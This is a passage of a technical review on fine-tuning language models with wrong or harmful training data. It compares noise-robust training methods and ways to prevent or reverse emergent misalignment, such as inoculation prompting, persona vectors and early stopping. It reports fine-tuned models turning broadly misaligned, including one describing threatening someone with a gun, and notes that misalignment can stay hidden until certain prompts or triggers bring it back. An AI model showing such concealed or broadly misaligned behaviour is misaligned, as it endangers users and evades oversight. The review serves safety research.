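| StarCoder2 7B | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −4.3 | −7.1 | +2.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | +1.1 | +4.1 | +7.4 | +6.9 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +4.0 | +7.5 |

MANTRA usually helped at 10% and 15% noise, but overall it lowered the score in 10 of the 40 cases. The abstract nevertheless says that all models improved on both tasks. Six of those ten cases had no added noise, so the method could only remove original examples, some of which were probably correct but difficult. MANTRA made CodeLlama's summaries worse at every noise rate.

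The commit test has only 88 examples, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The large gain in Qwen2.5-Coder's summaries is more convincing. At 15% noise, the summary score fell from 10.9 to 2.7 with ordinary training, but only to 9.5 with MANTRA. However, a string of random tokens is much easier to spot than a plausible summary of the wrong function. Zhao and colleagues compared MANTRA only with ordinary training, so a filter applied before training might have worked just as well.

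### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the methods' limited capacity to memorise errors. According to Yuan and colleagues, they also found that this limited capacity made it harder to learn from correct labels.

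The newer GPT-2 comparison, with 40% of sentiment labels flipped, showed no such advantage. Full fine-tuning classified only 16 more of the 1,000 test reviews correctly, too small a difference to favour either method. The comparison also covers just one small model and one task, so it doesn't refute the earlier result.

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives a theoretical reason why LoRA tolerates wrong labels. A rank-$r$ change to a $d \times k$ weight matrix has $r(d+k-r)$ degrees of freedom, and once the number of examples exceeds this, the change cannot fit some sets of labels. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, this limit is about 131,000 examples, and a large model has many such matrices. A typical set of 10,000 one-word labels is far below this limit. In Steele's experiments on news topics, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not memorise all the wrong labels, but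 those of rank 32 and 64 nearly could, even at 40% noise.

The theory also predicts that the best rank falls slightly as noise rises. For the values Steele considers typical, going from no noise to 40% noise lowers the best rank by 6% to 11%. Steele did not test LoRA against full fine-tuning, so this work explains how LoRA might resist errors but does not show that it resists them better than full fine-tuning does.

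The same study tested label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the label to the other classes. This mainly keeps the model from becoming too confident and hardly reduces the influence of a label to which the model assigns low probability. Smoothing showed no benefit in single runs with 30% random errors. DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored 91.7% on news topics with smoothing and 91.5% without it, and 88.0% on film reviews in both cases.

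### Stopping before memorisation

Stopping early needs no new loss and no extra model. In Steele's simplified model of LoRA training, memorisation begins around the time

$$t^* \propto \frac{1}{\gamma\sigma}\log\frac{1}{\eta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ the strength of the weakest pattern the adapter learns from clean data, and $\eta$ the noise rate. Going from 5% to 40% noise shortens this time by about two thirds, so noisier data calls for shorter training. Steele's experiment on news topics showed the expected order: the loss on correct labels fell quickly, while the loss on wrong ones stayed level for a time before it fell too.

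Developers usually choose when to stop training by testing the model on held-out examples after each epoch. If fewer than half of those examples are mislabeled and the errors are random, a more accurate model should still score higher on average, so this method works without clean labels, given enough examples. If the held-out examples contain the same systematic errors as the training data, the score keeps rising as the model learns those errors, so the developer needs a small set that experts have checked. Even then, stopping early may not help much, because models can learn systematic errors from the start.

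A small held-out set makes the choice of epoch unreliable. In Zhao and colleagues' commit task, which had 85 held-out examples, noisy labels made the scores rise and fall repeatedly between epochs, so the best epoch may have scored highest by chance. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' experiments, learning the annotators' reliabilities reduced the need to stop early. When they trained five times as long, this method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning grew on four of the five tests. On PubMedQA, which has a small training set, both methods got worse.

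### Tests on free text and safety

There is much less evidence for free text than for classification. The results for REALM, label smoothing and the GPT-2 comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning cover only classification or multiple-choice questions. The probability loss and MANTRA were also tested on longer text, but the errors in MANTRA's longer-text data were meaningless strings, and the main experiments on the probability loss used data with an unknown noise rate.

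None of these studies measured refusals or emergent misalignment. One of REALM's datasets concerns toxic comments, but it was used to test whether the model could recognise them, not whether it would write them. Methods that discount surprising labels might weaken the effect of absurd or openly malicious answers, because a well-behaved model assigns those answers low probability. They would probably help less with subtly harmful advice, because most of its words are plausible.

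## Preventing and reversing the safety damage

Data cleaning and noise-tolerant training aim mainly to protect accuracy. Other methods try to stop wrong answers from making a model misbehave more widely, or to undo that misbehaviour afterwards. Most of them leave the wrong answers in place, so a treated model may stop recommending crimes but still write insecure code.

### Screening data with persona vectors

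A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues obtain one by having the model answer the same questions twice, once under instructions to show the trait and once under instructions to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

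To screen a dataset, the developer runs the untuned model over each training answer, averages the activations $h$ over the answer's tokens, and calculates the projection

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A high score means the answer resembles text that shows the trait. Topic and style also affect the score, so the developer should compare it with the score for good answers to the same prompts. Screening requires access to the model's activations but no fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished OLMo 3 7B, so the vectors may not need frequent updating.

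Runjin Chen and colleagues reported that the further fine-tuning moved a model along the vector for a trait, the more strongly the model showed that trait. Screening training data requires predicting this effect from the data alone. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried such screening on their sets of wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. In every subject, the scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose with the wrongness of the answers, as did misalignment after training.

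In a harder test, the vectors could not distinguish the instructed answers in the false-fact experiments from the immersive ones. Both kinds scored higher than true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their scores were about the same, even though the instructed answers usually caused more misalignment. The vectors could be used to flag the data as false, but not to predict how much harm it would do. They also cover only the traits a developer has thought to measure.

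Text-based filters did worse. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Anthropic researchers also showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict more directly whether fine-tuning on a dataset will increase misbehaviour. A language model reads samples of the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common each kind of failure is and how often the untuned model already shows it. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen case in which misbehaviour increased had an 80% chance of receiving a higher risk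 score than one in which it did not. When language models were asked for a forecast directly, the best reached an AUROC of 0.65.

The forecaster's balanced accuracy was about 70%, and misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, only about four in ten of its warnings would be correct. When Chen and colleagues used the ratings to remove examples from UltraChat, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice safety questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

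### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also used their 12 open models, each trained on 5,400 examples of insecure code, to test whether a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

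Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs and three in one, which makes seven affected runs. For each of these, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version, or checkpoint, that did not differ significantly from the secure-code control:

| Model and run | Alignment lost by the end, compared with control | Last safe step (of about 40) | Insecure-coding skill learned by then |
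|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 3.06 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 2.29 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 1.02 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 1.21 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, second | 2.06 | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, early stopping avoided detectable misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned. The average share of the task learned across all seven was 93%. The right moment to stop varied, even between two runs of the same model, so a developer has to test the checkpoints of each run. The method also needs a control trained on good answers, which a developer with a faulty dataset may not have. A checkpoint that passes the test may still be misaligned, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance.

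OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers reduced GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default. The model still learned 97.7% of the task, while its alignment gap from the control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate. The paper also gives the original gap as 13.4 points out of 100. If that figure comes from the same test, the reduction is closer to 58%.

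### When the task itself is wrong

The "task" in these results is writing insecure code, so early stopping preserved 75% to 100% of a fault that a developer would want to avoid. The resulting model may no longer talk about threatening people with guns, but it still writes programs that are vulnerable to attack.

This is useful to someone who wants the bad behaviour in a limited setting. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes realistic but incorrect medical advice for testing students and stays truthful when it grades their answers. A developer whose dataset contains accidental errors wants the model to learn the skill without the errors, and the experiment did not test whether early stopping can achieve this. If a model learns the skill and the errors at the same rate, stopping early loses some of the skill and still leaves most of the errors.

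Early stopping worked much less well on reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned. The last safe checkpoint came, on average, after only 39% of the fall in training loss, and none of the 11 models with a safe checkpoint had completed 90% of the fall by then. This is partly because the alignment test covers harm and safety, which the medical answers directly concern. A decline in truthfulness was easier to avoid. Four of the six models with a safe checkpoint on that measure had completed at least 90% of the fall in loss by that point.

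The researchers also gave two early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version. Under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for its fully trained version. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mainly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

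### Steering during training

Another way to keep the wider misbehaviour out is to control the model's activations while it trains. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, training uses

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This may seem backwards, because it pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. But bad answers are then already more probable, so training has less reason to change the weights in that direction. Without the added vector, the finished model should behave more like the original.

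Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes chosen directions from the activations during training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a roughly tenfold reduction in misalignment from this method in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. The developer needs full access to the model and has to interpret its internal features first. The method can also remove too much. When Nadaf removed persona directions throughout training, both the misalignment and the narrow behaviour in the training data disappeared.

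*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a more selective procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the bad data until it becomes misaligned.
2. Find the internal features that changed, and keep those that cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened.
3. Fine-tune the original model again with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction.

The penalty is meant to preserve behaviour in the trained field, including any errors. It also requires training the model twice, the first time to make it misaligned on purpose.

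In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) add a penalty based on KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the original model. A model trained with this penalty could learn the narrow bad behaviour without the broad one. Without the penalty, the broad solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to small disturbances, which explains why ordinary training tends to find it. Here too, however, the method leaves the bad answers in place.

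### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no access to the model's internals. The developer adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, without changing their answers, and removes the prompt when the model is in use.

The prompt works much like preventative steering. If a system prompt raises the probability of a bad target token from 0.05 to 0.60, the size of the gradient on its logit, $1-p$, falls from 0.95 to 0.40. The model also learns to associate some of the bad behaviour with the prompt, which is absent after training. Under the persona explanation, training shifts the model less towards a bad character in general, because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers.

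Tan and colleagues tested how selective this can be with two harmless traits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct mathematics answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, 75% of its later answers to a set of short questions were in English capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, 96% were in ordinary Spanish. The separation was less reliable under a slightly different test prompt, where the share in English capitals fell to 35%.

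The method greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. It worked for training data containing insecure code, answers that exploit the way a task is graded, and answers expressing unusual tastes in art and music. In GPT-4.1-mini, the misalignment rate fell from about 20% to about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary. Tan and colleagues counted answers as misaligned if their alignment scores were below 50, a looser limit than the usual 30, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from most other studies.

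The wording of the prompt matters. Prompts containing the word "malicious" almost eliminated misalignment from insecure code, while "You are evil" had much less effect. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that did not mention errors failed. Developers therefore need some idea of what is wrong with their data, but they don't always need to know which examples are bad. In a mixture of secure and insecure code, a single prompt about malicious behaviour after an "unusual token" reduced the effect of a hidden trigger without naming the trigger.

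To test the mechanism further, the researchers taught a model that a character called Alice always answers in German. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation prompt when that model was trained on German answers, but it had no such effect on a model that had not learned the association. This supports the idea that an inoculation prompt works only if it makes the training answers less surprising. A related experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result, so the explanation is incomplete.

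Inoculated models scored about the same on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and MMLU as models trained on the same data without the prompt, though both lost some accuracy compared with the untuned model. Inoculated models complied with harmful requests slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less, so the method can weaken a trait that the developer wants to keep.

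Inoculated models still wrote highly insecure code without the training prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because their prompt described general malice rather than the coding fault. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports better results for risky advice. Its method prepares the model in an earlier stage of training and, in one version, reduced misalignment from 49% to 21% in the trained field and from 41% to 17% outside it. Inoculation prompting did better in the trained field and about equally well outside it. Whether inoculation corrects the original fault may therefore depend on how closely the prompt describes it.

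Inoculated models can still misbehave in some contexts. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back with the prompt "You write secure code", and *Conditional misalignment* reports the same for GPT-4.1 with a system prompt describing it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that bring back the most bad behaviour produce activations similar to those of the training prompt. Developers could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test.

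### Retraining on correct answers

A short period of training on good answers can remove most of a model's visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. That makes 140 examples, although they give the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. The same amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, so the good answers did not have to come from the same field.

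The field of the retraining examples mattered more for the original fault, writing insecure code, than for the wider misbehaviour. By the end of retraining, the model given secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one given health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good answers from the original field reverse more of the earlier training, while those from another field mainly suppress the wider misbehaviour. They do not report how many examples it takes to restore the original coding quality, or whether retraining affected other abilities.

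Retraining also left some problems unresolved. On a broader set of tests, several kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. In the earlier experiment with 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o still gave a few misaligned answers to questions formatted like code. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that one round of training on good data reduced misalignment in a model that handles images as well as text, but a considerable amount remained. GPT-4o's near-complete recovery may therefore not carry over to other models.

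### Steering the finished model

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust the activations each time the model answers. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment by subtracting the toxic persona feature. They limited the strength of the subtraction so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

Steering can repair one aspect of behaviour much better than another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* took a direction for honesty from the original Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a version trained on risky financial advice. Two forms of steering raised honesty on the MASK benchmark from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. The misalignment rate fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, which a test of honesty alone would not have shown.

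In the vision-language experiments, steering reduced misalignment less than retraining did. Steering also has to be applied every time the model runs, so a user who can run the weights without it gets the misaligned model.

### Diluting the fine-tuned weights

Developers often merge separately fine-tuned models by averaging their weight changes. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested what this does to misaligned adapters, the weights that LoRA adds to a model. They mixed each adapter with another:

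$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{misaligned}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the other adapter, scaled to a similar size. They then measured how much of the original misbehaviour remained. These are the results for broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B:

| Share of the other adapter | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other adapter harmless | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
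| Other adapter also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |

The second row is relative to the weighted average of the two misaligned models. Dilution works only if the other adapter isn't broadly misaligned too. Combining two adapters trained on bad advice in different fields can preserve their broad misalignment.

The tendency to give bad medical answers persisted more than the broad misalignment did. With 40% of a harmless adapter, the model trained on bad medical advice kept 37% of that tendency but 10% of its broad misalignment. If it had originally given bad answers to 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to 30% of unrelated ones, those rates would now be about 22% and 3%. Such a model could easily pass a general safety test while still giving dangerous medical advice.

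Zhou and Rodolà tested four adapters and two base models, and found a significant difference in the same direction in 22 of 28 comparisons and never in the opposite direction. To look for a cause, they deleted random parts of an adapter without adding another one. With 75% of their entries left, the Qwen adapters kept 67% of the narrow fault and 48% of the broad misalignment. The narrow behaviour seems to survive more damage because it is stored more redundantly.

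A harmless adapter trained for document retrieval did better than the others. Without the adjustment for size, a 10% share of it removed both kinds of misbehaviour from the Llama models. Dilution can therefore sometimes correct behaviour in the trained field, but the developer has to test whether it does. The experiments covered only LoRA adapters whose trained behaviour was harmful, so they don't show how much of a useful skill dilution would preserve.

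### Access needed and effect on the trained field

| Method | What the developer needs | Wrong answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-vector screening | The model's activations and good answers for comparison | Unchanged unless the developer removes the flagged data |
| Early stopping | Intermediate checkpoints and a good-data control | 75% to 100% of the insecure-coding skill remained |
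| Lower learning rate | Control of the learning rate | Almost all of the insecure-coding skill remained |
| Steering during training | Full access to the model | Depends on the directions removed or penalised |
| Inoculation prompting | Control of the training prompts | Insecure code remained; risky advice became less common |
| Retraining on correct answers | Correct answers and further fine-tuning | Improved more with answers from the same field |
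| Steering the finished model | The model's activations whenever it runs | Little direct evidence |
| Weight dilution | The adapter's weights and a harmless adapter | Declined more slowly than broad misalignment |

Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service can use only a few of these methods: inoculation prompting, retraining, and, where the service allows it, a lower learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein also list early stopping as suitable for closed models, but they could not use it on GPT-4o. They tried to imitate checkpoints by training on small pieces of the dataset in turn, and found this impractical.
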